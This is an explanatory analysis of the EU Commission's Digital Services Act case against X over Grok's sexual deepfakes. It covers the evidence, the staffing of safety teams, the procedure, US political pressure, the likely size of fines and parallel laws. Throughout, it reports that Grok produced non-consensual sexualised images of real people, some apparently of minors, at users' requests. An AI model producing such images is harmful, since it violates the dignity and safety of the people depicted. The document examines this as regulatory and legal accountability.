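Musk defended Grok on 14 January, saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and adding "Literally zero". The Independent reports that he also said Grok's US version would allow upper-body nudity of imaginary people.

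Musk's denial concerns only nudity, whereas CCDH's count included underwear and swimwear, so its 101 images do not contradict him. The evidence from standalone Grok is harder to reconcile with what he said. A week before he spoke, WIRED had published Bouchaud's review of archived material, some of which appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. Musk may not have known about the review, but X's duties under the DSA do not depend on what its owner knows. His denial also does not address the adult women who appeared in most of the pictures.

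### Safety staff at xAI and X

Article 35 lists internal resources among the possible measures, which makes xAI's staffing relevant. The figure of two or three people on its safety team comes from The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which reported that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle attributes the figure to internal documents, but the newspaper attributes it to two people. Some of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously. Vergnolle contrasts the team's size with an estimated 83.5 million monthly Grok users at the end of that year.

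The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so other employees may have worked on image filters. But former employees describe a wider lack of interest in safety. According to The Decoder, one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The same person said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Their account fits the weak safeguards that outside testers found, though former employees may have grievances. xAI has since tried to hire more safety experts, according to The Independent.

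The Washington Post's report about X itself may matter more to the Commission. According to two of its sources, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make possibly illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. If those messages exist, the Commission's order to keep documents should cover them. They would make it much harder for X to argue that it had not foreseen the risk, and would show that management had failed rather than the safety staff.

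### Measures taken after the harm

Article 34 required X to assess the risks before launch. If the Commission proves that X did not, the restrictions X introduced in January are no defence to that breach.

Article 35 gives X more room to defend itself, because it does not state when measures must be in place. X could argue that no filter stops every harmful image, and that a reasonable company launches a product, watches how people use it and corrects what goes wrong. AI Forensics accepts that no filter is perfect, since generative models are not fully predictable. X's argument would be persuasive if the problem had first appeared on New Year's Eve, but the "remove her clothes" requests had been public since May, and X made photo editing easier to find in December. Requiring an assessment before launch would also make little sense if the platform could then wait for the harm before acting.

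The Commission can therefore assess the periods before and after the restrictions separately. For the earlier period, the size of the surge and how quickly output later fell are strong evidence that X lacked effective measures. For the later period, X has a reasonable case on the @grok account and a weak one on Grok's other functions inside X, at least in January. There is too little evidence from after January to judge either with much confidence.

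The later period matters most for the remedy. If the restrictions work, the Commission has less to order X to change, and X could offer to make them binding as commitments. If they work only for some functions or in some countries, the Commission has a reason to demand more. Prompt and effective action could also support a lower fine by shortening the breach, though it would not undo any breach before 9 January.

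X's logs would be better evidence than journalists' tests of whether the restrictions reduced the risk. They should record how many requests for images of real people Grok received from the EU each day, how many it refused, and whether the refusals began before or after X announced the restrictions. The Commission can ask X for these records.

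## How the case proceeds and where it stands

The Commission can order X to hand over its logs, but has not said publicly whether it has done so. In early December 2026, more than ten months after opening the Grok case, the Commission was apparently still gathering evidence. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

### From evidence to a decision

The Commission usually begins with requests for information. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. The Commission sent X such a request in January 2025 as part of the 2023 case, according to the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, which gives the main steps in each DSA case up to 6 November 2026.

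The Commission can also interview anyone who agrees to talk, perhaps including the former xAI employees who told journalists about the company's attitude to safety. It can inspect a company's premises, copy records and make staff explain how an algorithm works. X's EU company is in Ireland, but xAI is an American company, and EU inspectors have no powers in the United States. The Commission therefore depends more on its power to order access to databases and algorithms when it investigates Grok.

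The European Commission said on 3 December that its case against Meta over scam advertisements relied on public evidence from outside the company, Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It could build the Grok case in much the same way, using the researchers' counts as the outside evidence.

If the evidence points to a breach, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, a written statement of its provisional view. The company may then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. Meanwhile the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of the national regulators. The board's opinion is not binding.

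After that, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, or close the case if it finds no breach. The company can offer commitments at any stage, which become legally binding if the Commission accepts them. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission accepts. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency, which TikTok had up to 12 months to carry out, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. That day it also fined X €120 million, partly over advertising transparency. A single case can also lead to both commitments and a fine. In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress on some points and sent it preliminary findings on others, and 13 months later it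 fined AliExpress €550 million.

### The Grok case in December 2026

The only step the Commission lists in the Grok case is the opening of the investigation on 26 January. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as undecided.

In the most recent entry for X, dated 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches behind the December 2025 fine. The plan does not directly concern sexual deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, X promised a better searchable archive of advertisements and free access to public data for eligible researchers. If X provides that access, researchers may be able to measure what the @grok account posts now.

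The list is incomplete. It omits the Commission's September 2025 request for information about Grok and its January 2026 order to keep documents about Grok. The Commission may therefore have sent X more questions since January without listing them.

The list shows no extension of the order to keep documents, which expires on 31 December 2026, but for the same reason it probably would not show one even if the Commission had extended the order. If the order lapsed, X would still have to keep the documents supporting its risk assessments for three years, but it might be free to delete other useful evidence, such as staff messages about Grok's safeguards.

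Officials have given no date for a decision. The Commission's January promise to investigate "as a matter of priority" is little indication of timing, because Virkkunen (2025) had already used the same phrase about all open DSA investigations in a written answer to a member of the European Parliament (*Parliamentary question*). She added that the Commission could not comment on the findings of ongoing investigations because they were confidential. Experts who spoke to the German broadcaster DW in late January thought the case could take months (*Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?*, 2026).

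### Why there were no interim measures

Some politicians wanted the Commission to stop Grok's image editing at once. In Renew Europe's *Grok's AI porn must stop* (2026), Veronika Cifrová, a member of the European Parliament's liberal group, argued that the Commission could open proceedings immediately and suspend Grok temporarily.

The power she had in mind is in Article 70 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces. The Commission can order interim measures if:

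- it has opened proceedings that may lead to a non-compliance decision;
- the matter is urgent because users of the service risk serious damage;
- it has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

The order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. Under Recital 142, interim measures should prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. Sexual deepfakes fit this description well, because a fine years later will not remove the copies that strangers have already made.

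The conditions in Article 70 were harder to meet. Until 26 January the Commission had no open case on Grok, although it could perhaps have used the 2023 case, which already covered illegal content on X. By then the surge was over and X had restricted the @grok account, so the Commission would have had trouble showing that the account still posed an emergency. It had a better argument about Grok's other functions inside X, which still undressed people in pictures when journalists tested them. X could also have pointed out that Article 70 refers to damage to the service's users, while some of the people in the pictures, especially children, may have had no account.

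The Commission only partly explained its position on interim measures. When it opened the case, it said it could impose them if X did not make "meaningful adjustments". That same day, however, an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

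These statements are compatible if the Commission thought X had ended the emergency but not solved the problem, which is roughly how Heise explained the decision at the time. But the Commission does not seem to have said which adjustments it would consider meaningful, and it announced no interim measures after journalists found new deepfakes in April and June.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission came closest to using interim measures under the DSA in its 2024 case over TikTok Lite, a simplified version of TikTok launched in France and Spain that spring. The app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the programme would make TikTok more addictive, particularly for children, and suspected that TikTok had launched it without first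 assessing that risk.

The case moved very fast:

- **17 April 2024:** The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline.
- **22 April:** The Commission opened proceedings, demanded the assessment by formal decision, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme in the EU.
- **24 April:** TikTok suspended the programme itself.
- **5 August:** The Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. It then closed the case, 105 days after opening it.

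The Commission suspected TikTok, much as it suspects X, of launching a risky feature without first doing the assessment required of very large platforms. It set a short deadline to find out quickly whether TikTok could produce a report. It may have asked X the same question about Grok.

The Grok case is less likely to end the same way as the TikTok Lite case. TikTok gave up a new programme that it offered in two countries, while Grok is one of the main products of X's parent company. The Commission also acted against TikTok Lite before much harm could occur. Commitments from X would protect people in future but would not establish who was responsible for the January surge.

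Such a finding could help victims in court, where their cases would be easier to make if the Commission had already established a breach. Users who suffer damage from a breach of the DSA may seek compensation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). On the other hand, X could offer to block edits that undress real people in every form of Grok available in the EU. A binding promise to do that in early 2027 might help more people than a fine a year later.

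The TikTok Lite case is also of limited use as a legal precedent, because the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments without deciding whether the company had broken the law or what makes a feature's impact "critical".

### How long other cases have taken

The table gives the dates of the most relevant cases, with times counted from the opening of each.

| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Position on 5 December 2026 |
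|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 case | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 (7 months) | Fine on part of the case after 24 months; the rest still open |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Closed with commitments after 3½ months |
| Meta, April 2024 case | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 (18 months) | Open after 31 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 (9 months) | Fine after 19 months |
| Grok | 26 January 2026 | None | Open after 10 months |

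Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual. The Commission took about as long to reach them for the pornography sites Pornhub, XNXX and Stripchat, and 15 months for AliExpress.

The Temu case is a better guide to the timing of the Grok investigation than X's 2023 case, which produced the quickest preliminary findings, because the Commission's findings on Temu were about risk assessment. The quick findings against X concerned deceptive design, advertising and researchers' access to data, most of which a regulator can check by looking at the website. It is harder to judge whether a company properly assessed and reduced its risks, and the Commission has still not decided that part of the 2023 case after almost three years.

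In the three cases that have led to fines, the Commission took 10 months (Temu), 13 months (AliExpress) and 17 months (X) to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok in December 2026 would lead to a final decision between October 2027 and May 2028.

### The dispute over pace

Critics called for quick action from the start. When the case opened, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, said that "any delay enables further real-world harm". Ten days earlier, the Irish Labour Party had argued that the evidence already justified decisive action and that preparatory steps alone might not protect people as EU law requires.

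Vergnolle is more worried about the law's credibility. She asks what anyone can expect of the DSA on disinformation or addictive design if the Commission cannot enforce it in a case about child sexual abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* similarly argues that the investigation has to yield results for the DSA to fulfil its potential.

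Vergnolle is right about the stakes, but the case isn't easy even though the images are clearly illegal, because the Commission has to prove that X failed to assess and reduce its risks. That requires evidence of what X knew and did before each launch.

The Commission's defence is that its decisions must hold up in court. Speaking about the €120 million fine in September 2026, Regnier said the Commission enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The same concern applies to Grok. X and Musk are already challenging that fine and would very likely challenge another. If a court annulled a rushed decision on Grok, the DSA's credibility would suffer more than it would from another six months of waiting.

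The Commission can build a solid case without resolving every issue at once. It split its 2023 case against X, fining the company over the simpler breaches while it kept investigating the rest. Here, it could first decide whether X had to submit an ad hoc report on Grok's image editing and whether it did, and leave the harder question of X's safeguards for later.

The harm from the delay depends largely on whether Grok still makes sexual deepfakes in large numbers. If it does, people are being harmed while the Commission investigates. If X's restrictions work, a slow decision mainly postpones accountability for what happened in January. There has been little measurement since then, so the Commission should at least publish what it knows about how many deepfakes Grok still makes.

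### Pressure from the United States

Some critics suspect that the Commission is holding back for fear of the US government. The pressure itself is well documented.

Donald Trump has called EU penalties on American companies a "form of taxation" and compared fines on tech companies to "overseas extortion". The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025) quoted these remarks that July, days after Trump threatened the EU with a 30% tariff. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has linked lower tariffs to weaker EU tech rules, according to DW.

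In September 2025 the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing titled "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation". Republican lawmakers have also called EU rules "outright regulatory imperialism", as Brussels Signal's *MEPs want independent EU social media to counter X after Grok scandal* (2026) reported.

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge when the Commission opened its first cases against X and TikTok, and CCDH's Imran Ahmed. The bans came before the surge in Grok's images, so they were not a response to this case. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X in its court challenge to the December 2025 fine.

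The effect of this is much less clear. The Irish Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had stalled its 2023 case against X during trade talks, and that officials in Brussels regarded all decisions about US companies as politically sensitive. The EU replied that the investigation was continuing and was unconnected to the talks, according to Stol.it's *EU verzögert wegen US-Zollgesprächen Ermittlungen gegen Kurznachrichtendienst X*. That September, The Irish Times' *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels* (2025) reported that critics had also accused von der Leyen of delaying the decision to avoid antagonising Trump. The Commission fined X three months later.

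The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that von der Leyen's office had delayed opening the Grok case because of a tariff dispute with the US over Greenland, according to DW. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, told DW that the delay was a big mistake and that there had been "a lot of fear" about the American reaction.

If Handelsblatt was right, the delay was probably short. The Commission opened the case less than four weeks after the surge began on 31 December. It opened its earlier case against X almost ten weeks after sending the company its first questions in 2023, and its Temu case four months after its first questions. It has also moved faster, opening the TikTok Lite case within five days.

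The report concerns only the opening of the investigation, and no similar evidence has emerged that US pressure slowed it afterwards. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, an academic analysis written before the first DSA fine, blamed slow enforcement on both the law's complexity and transatlantic tensions. That seems plausible in general, but it doesn't show how much either factor matters in this case.

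Of the three companies the Commission has fined under the DSA, X is American, and AliExpress and Temu are Chinese. The Commission reached its decision on X faster than on AliExpress but more slowly than on Temu. These fines do not show that it has spared American companies, but three cases are too few to rule out political influence.

### The free-speech objection

US officials have criticised the DSA as online censorship. They argue that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid very large fines for failing to manage vaguely defined risks, and that if a platform applies the same rules everywhere, Americans lose speech that the US Constitution protects. The Justice Department also accuses the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies that the department considers outside the EU's jurisdiction.

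Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, Cook and Chan reported. This answers the complaint about jurisdiction better than the one about speech, since a sovereign government can also pass laws that restrict speech too much. A better answer to the speech complaint is that the DSA does not itself define what content is illegal and requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks.

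The objection is weaker in the Grok case than in most others. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. X says it also prohibits such images. The Commission mainly suspects that X did not assess the risks of its own tool, a duty X could have met without deleting anyone's post.

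This concern is stronger for borderline images. Many of Grok's bikini pictures are probably not explicit enough for the American law, and some are lawful in parts of the EU, but the Commission's case can still cover them. Both legal systems may protect a user who puts a politician in a swimsuit as a joke. The Commission could address much of this concern by asking X for safeguards on edits that sexualise photographs of real people, rather than for broader limits on what users may post.

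## What X could be made to pay

For each breach over Grok, the Commission could fine X up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. That is about €1 billion if the turnover of the whole SpaceX group counts, but probably less than €170 million if only X's does. Judging by the Commission's fines so far, the actual amount would be well below €1 billion.

### The sanctions in the DSA

The DSA has three financial sanctions for very large platforms. Each limit depends on turnover in the financial year before the decision.

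| Sanction | What triggers it | Limit | For each €1 billion of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a breach | Breaking the DSA, an interim order or binding commitments | 6% of annual turnover | €60 million |
| Fine for obstruction | Giving false or incomplete information, refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to keep documents | 1% of annual turnover | €10 million |
| Periodic payments | Failing to comply with certain Commission decisions | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | About €137,000 a day |

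The Commission can impose the first fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent. *Enforcement and Penalties under the EU Digital Services Act*, a guide from the advertising industry body EDAA, describes the 1% fine as a penalty for minor infringements, such as failing to answer a request for information.

The 1% fine could still matter in the Grok case. According to the text of Article 74 that Prighter reproduces, the fine also applies to breaches of measures under Article 72, which the Commission used in January to order X to keep documents about Grok. If X deleted staff messages covered by that order, the Commission could fine it without proving anything about deepfakes. The Commission would first have to send X preliminary findings on the deletion, and the amount would partly depend on how much X had delayed the case.

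The cap on the main fine is 6%, which the European Commission confirmed again on 3 December 2026 in its announcement about Meta. The 5% figure applies only to periodic payments, which are used to make a company obey, for example by answering a binding request for information or ending a breach.

Article 76 caps periodic penalty payments at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which is ambiguous. Peers reads it as 5% of annual turnover for every day. On that reading, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe €50 million a day, or a full year's turnover in 20 days. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this. Applying "average daily" to turnover as well as income makes more sense, and gives €1 billion ÷ 365 × 5%, or about €137,000 a day.

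### Enhanced supervision and suspension

If the Commission finds that X broke the DSA, it must also order X to end the breach. That order could matter more to victims than a fine, because it could lead to better safeguards in Grok.

Because the suspected breaches fall under the special regime for very large platforms, a finding against X would also bring enhanced supervision under Article 75. X would have to draw up an action plan that included an independent audit of how it was carried out. After hearing the board of national regulators, the Commission would decide whether the plan was good enough, and would then monitor the results. If X produced no plan or a poor one, the Commission could impose periodic payments.

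In rare cases, a court can temporarily suspend a service. The Commission must first exhaust its other DSA powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm that no other law can prevent. The Commission can then ask the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, to act. The regulator must demand a plan from X's management before going to court, and it can seek a suspension only if the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The suspension lasts four weeks and can be extended.

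Peers calls the threshold for a ban very high. Child sexual abuse material might meet the condition about crime, but edits that put adults in bikinis probably would not. X also restricted the @grok account within days of the surge, so it is very unlikely to be suspended over Grok.

### The €120 million decision against X

The best guide to a fine over Grok is the Commission's decision of 5 December 2025 against X, the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

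The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in Washington released the full text of the decision in late January 2026, according to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). The Commission did not publish it until May, as MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reported.

The Commission had opened the case on 18 December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. X replied that September. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its arguments, and the Commission answered that it was still investigating. In December 2025 it fined X for three breaches, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out.

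| Subject | What the Commission found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Verification badges | X sold the blue checkmark that had once shown that Twitter had verified an account, so users could wrongly trust the buyers | €45 million |
| Advertising records | X's public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable | €35 million |
| Researchers' data access | X rejected eligible researchers, delayed their access and banned them from collecting public data themselves | €40 million |

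The Commission considered the four factors that the DSA lists for setting a fine:

- **Nature:** It called the badge breach particularly serious because it broke an express ban and harmed users directly. It called the other two at least serious, since they mainly harmed research and supervision.
- **Gravity:** It considered X's reach of more than 109 million monthly EU users, the need to deter a company of this size, and the money X could make from the breaches, such as subscriptions that came with a badge.
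- **Duration:** All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which it considered a medium duration.
- **Recurrence:** This did not apply, because X had not received such a decision before.

The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and treated the novelty of the DSA as a mitigating one. X had argued that the rules were vague, that it had acted in good faith, and that the law was too new to justify any fine. The Commission replied that novelty could reduce a fine but not rule one out.

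The decision contains no formula for turning these factors into an amount, and the Commission describes its assessment of seriousness as qualitative. Eunews (2025) reported the same explanation from Brussels, that the DSA requires fines to be proportional rather than set as a percentage of turnover. The likely fine for Grok therefore cannot be calculated from X's revenue, though revenue sets the upper limit and influences how much is needed to deter the company.

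### The action plan

X also had to correct the three breaches. It had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the badges and 90 to fix them. It also had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access, which were under enhanced supervision.

The Commission approved the plan in July 2026, more than seven months after the decision, without cancelling the fine. X might therefore need many months after a finding over Grok to put new safeguards in place under Article 75. The Commission could shorten this by describing in its decision the changes it expects, as it did for the badges and the archive.

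The National Law Review compared X's fine with the case of TikTok, which avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by making commitments. It concluded that the difference did not appear to be mainly due to how serious the problems were. X would probably save more money by settling the Grok case than through any mitigating circumstance.

### The same factors applied to Grok

The nature of the suspected breach would probably increase any fine, because a sexual deepfake harms a person much more directly than a badly designed advertising archive does. X can reply that the duty to assess risks is procedural, and that users asked for the images. But in the December decision, the Commission treated the breach over researchers' data as more serious because it made X's risk management harder to supervise. The Commission would therefore be unlikely to treat a failure in risk management itself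 as less serious.

X's reach in the EU has grown slightly since then, to 115 million monthly users. The Commission could also count what X earned from Grok, including from anyone who subscribed to get past the January paywall. That income may be small, but it resembles the badge subscriptions the Commission considered in 2025.

The duration of any breach is harder to judge. Photo editing reached X in March 2025, so a breach that began then and ended with the January restrictions would have lasted about ten months. It would be longer if the Commission counted from the launch of the image generator in August 2024, or found that X's safeguards were still inadequate.

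X already has one decision against it, from December, but those breaches concerned different duties, and the DSA does not define recurrence. The Commission would have a weak case for raising a Grok fine because of misleading badges, and a weaker one if the EU's General Court annulled the December decision.

X can no longer rely much on the DSA being new, since the Commission has fined three companies under it. X could still argue that nobody had yet explained how the rules apply to a chatbot inside a social network.

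The €200 million fine on Temu concerned the duty to assess risks, which is also central to the Grok case. It was more than four times the largest of X's three fines. If the Commission treats X similarly, a breach of that duty alone could cost X more than all its earlier breaches combined. The comparison is rough because Temu sells goods and its parent company has much higher revenue than X, and a larger company may need a larger fine to deter it.

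Given these cases, a fine in the low hundreds of millions of euros seems more likely than one near €1 billion. The fine could be higher if the Commission finds that X ignored internal warnings, and X could avoid one altogether if the Commission accepts commitments from it.

### Whose turnover counts

The DSA bases the cap on fines on the turnover of the "provider" but does not define that word. In the earlier case, X argued that the provider was its Irish company, the only one named in the decision that designated X as a very large platform. The Commission decided that the provider was a single economic unit made up of the Irish company, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk himself. It made all four jointly liable, so it can demand the full fine from any of them.

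The European Commission reasoned that a subsidiary often cannot comply alone, because its parent makes the important decisions. It borrowed EU competition law's test of whether one company has decisive influence over another. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to have such influence unless it can prove otherwise. As evidence of Musk's influence, the Commission cited his posts announcing changes to the badges and the prices for data access.

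The Commission based the cap on the turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk's ultimate control, not just that of the four parties it fined. In 2024 it had listed SpaceX, The Boring Company, Neuralink and xAI as part of that unit. Tesla, which Musk runs, was not on the list.

The Commission has a strong textual argument, because the DSA defines turnover by reference to the EU's merger rules, which add together the revenue of companies under common control. X objected that the DSA imposes its duties on a "provider", whereas competition law uses the word "undertaking". X also argued that a company should not answer for a breach unrelated to its own business. This second objection has some force for The Boring Company, which builds tunnels. The Commission answered that the law can hold a parent responsible for its subsidiary without such a link.

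The merger of February 2026 made it easier to include SpaceX. When the Commission fined X, only Musk connected SpaceX to the platform. SpaceX now owns X through xAI, so the Commission can apply its test to SpaceX as a parent company, without relying on Musk as the link. Musk also still controls SpaceX. In its *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its public share sale, SpaceX stated that he would hold more than half of the votes after the sale.

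SpaceX could object that it should not pay for what happened before it bought X, including the surge in Grok's sexual deepfakes. The Commission could reply that Musk controlled both companies throughout. That might not persuade a court that rejected the Commission's view that Musk is part of the provider.

### Calculating the cap

The published revenue figures are in dollars. The conversions below use about $1.14 to the euro, the rate in Cook and Chan's report of September 2026.

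| Turnover that counts | Revenue | Cap on the fine for one breach | Cap on periodic payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, 2025 | At most $3.2 billion | At most about €170 million | At most about €380,000 a day |
| SpaceX group, 2025 | $18.7 billion | About €980 million | About €2.2 million a day |
| SpaceX group, 2026, at the pace of its first half | $25.0 billion | About €1.3 billion | About €3.0 million a day |

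SpaceX does not publish X's revenue separately. Its AI segment, which includes xAI as well as X's advertising and subscriptions, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, so X's own revenue must have been lower.

The December decision leaves X's turnover blank, but the Commission states in it that the three fines together do not exceed 6% of X Holdings' 2024 turnover. That turnover was therefore at least €2 billion (€120 million ÷ 0.06). Unless X's revenue has fallen since, the cap for X alone is between €120 million and €170 million, so the Commission could not fine X as much as Temu for a single breach.

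Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) gives the group figure of $18.7 billion. This already includes xAI and X, because SpaceX recalculated its results back to 2023 as if the companies had been together, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Adding X's revenue would count it twice.

A slow investigation raises the maximum fine, because a decision in 2027 would be based on SpaceX's 2026 revenue, which is growing quickly. SpaceX took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports $7.81 billion for the second, 92% more than a year earlier. If the second half of the year matched the first, the total would be about $25 billion.

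The AI segment's revenue is also becoming a less reliable guide to X's own. SiliconANGLE reported that $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in the second quarter came from cloud services, which have little to do with the social network.

The cap applies to each breach separately. If the Commission found one breach in how X assessed Grok's risks and another in how X reduced them, the theoretical maximum fine for the group would be close to €2 billion, based on 2025 revenue.

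The Commission has fined X far less than the maximum allowed. The companies now in the group had a combined revenue of $14.0 billion in 2024, according to SpaceX's recalculated figures, or about €12.9 billion at that year's exchange rate. X's three fines together came to about 0.9% of that revenue, while the limit for each fine was 6%.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX has warned investors that investigations into Grok's images could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of access to some markets, and has said that it lost such access before. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company refers to allegations that people used its AI products to make non-consensual explicit images and sexualised content representing children.

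The amounts are less clear. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the 20 May filing, links Grok's images to more than $500 million that SpaceX had reserved for potential litigation losses. Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) reports that SpaceX said in August it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, a total that also covers privacy and patent disputes.

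The two figures may differ because SpaceX settled some claims or counted different kinds of loss. Neither is an estimate of a DSA fine over Grok. Under US accounting rules, a company reserves money for a loss when it considers the loss probable and can estimate it. That would be difficult here because the Commission has not yet sent preliminary findings. The August figure is less than a third of the maximum fine the group could face for one breach.

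In August 2024, before SpaceX and X merged, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of SpaceX's internet service, Starlink, over X's alleged breaches of the law. SpaceX warned in its filing that other countries could do the same. The Commission has no comparable power under the DSA to freeze a sister company's assets, but it can name a parent company in the decision and require it to pay.

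### The court challenge and what it could change

X's companies and Musk have brought challenges at the EU's General Court, but in the meantime they still had to either pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case. It warned that the fine, if upheld, "may have significant implications" for other American companies with digital services in the EU, Cook and Chan reported. If allowed to join, the department could support X's request for annulment but could not make separate demands.

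Much of the dispute does not affect the Grok investigation. The court could find that the blue checkmark did not deceive anyone, or that X's advertising archive was good enough, without affecting the duty to assess and reduce risks. Several arguments X made to the Commission before the fine would matter more to the Grok investigation if the court accepted them.

X's argument about who counts as the provider matters most for the amount. If the court agreed that only the Irish company or X Holdings counts, it would exclude most of the turnover behind a €1 billion cap. But the court could uphold the December fines without settling this, because they did not exceed 6% of X Holdings' turnover anyway. The court is more likely to have to decide whether Musk and the parent companies can share liability, which depends on much of the same reasoning.

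Even if the court accepted the Justice Department's related argument about jurisdiction, the Commission could still act against X's Irish company, because it is based in Dublin and provides X to EU users. The argument could therefore weaken the case for holding the group liable more than the case that X broke the law.

X's complaint that the DSA is vague could be stronger in the Grok case than in the one before the court. The duty to keep a searchable advertising archive is fairly concrete, but the DSA does not define when a new feature has a "critical impact" on risk. If the court required the Commission to give clearer guidance before fining a company, X could use that ruling to defend its decision not to assess Grok before launch. The ruling would help X less with the annual assessment, which it had to make regardless of any feature's impact.

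X also complained about its access to the Commission's evidence. A week before the decision, new lawyers for X asked to see the case file, and the Commission refused. If the court found that this or an earlier restriction had violated X's right to defend itself, it could annul the decision without ruling on the breaches. The Grok investigation has not yet reached the stage at which X may examine the file, so the Commission could still avoid the same mistake there.

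The General Court often takes two years or more to decide cases of this size, so the Commission may have to rule in the Grok investigation before it knows whether the court will uphold its first DSA fine.

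## Other European rules that reach the same images

If the Commission fines X over Grok, the people in the images will receive none of the money. A DSA decision would establish whether X managed its risks properly, but not whether making a particular image was unlawful or who owes the person in it compensation. It also may not cover standalone Grok.

Other authorities can deal with parts of this under other laws. The percentages in the table refer to worldwide annual turnover.

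| Authority | Law | Conduct judged | Standalone Grok covered? | Maximum sanction | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA | How X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | Disputed | 6% for each breach | Formal proceedings since January |
| AI Office, part of the Commission | AI Act | Offering a system that makes intimate images without consent, or CSAM, without adequate safeguards | Yes | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | Ban applies since 2 December; no known case on Grok |
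| Irish Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation | How X used people's personal data | Unclear | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher | Inquiry open since February |
| Investigating judges in Paris | French criminal law | Suspected complicity in spreading CSAM, sexual deepfakes and other offences | Unclear; prosecutors also name xAI | Two years in prison and €60,000 for a sexual deepfake; more for CSAM | Judicial investigation since May |
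| National police and courts | National laws under the directive on violence against women | Publishing sexual deepfakes | Only if someone publishes the image | Set by each country; at least one year in prison | Countries have until June 2027 to pass these laws |

For the SpaceX group, 7% of turnover in 2025 would be about €1.15 billion and 4% about €660 million. The authorities cannot simply add these amounts together. Under recital 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the new ban to the AI Act, they should take into account final fines for the same conduct under other rules, so that the total stays proportionate.

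### What the AI Act now bans

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 EU regulation that sets stricter rules for AI systems with more dangerous uses. Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits, such as some forms of social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the list has included "nudification" since 2 December 2026.

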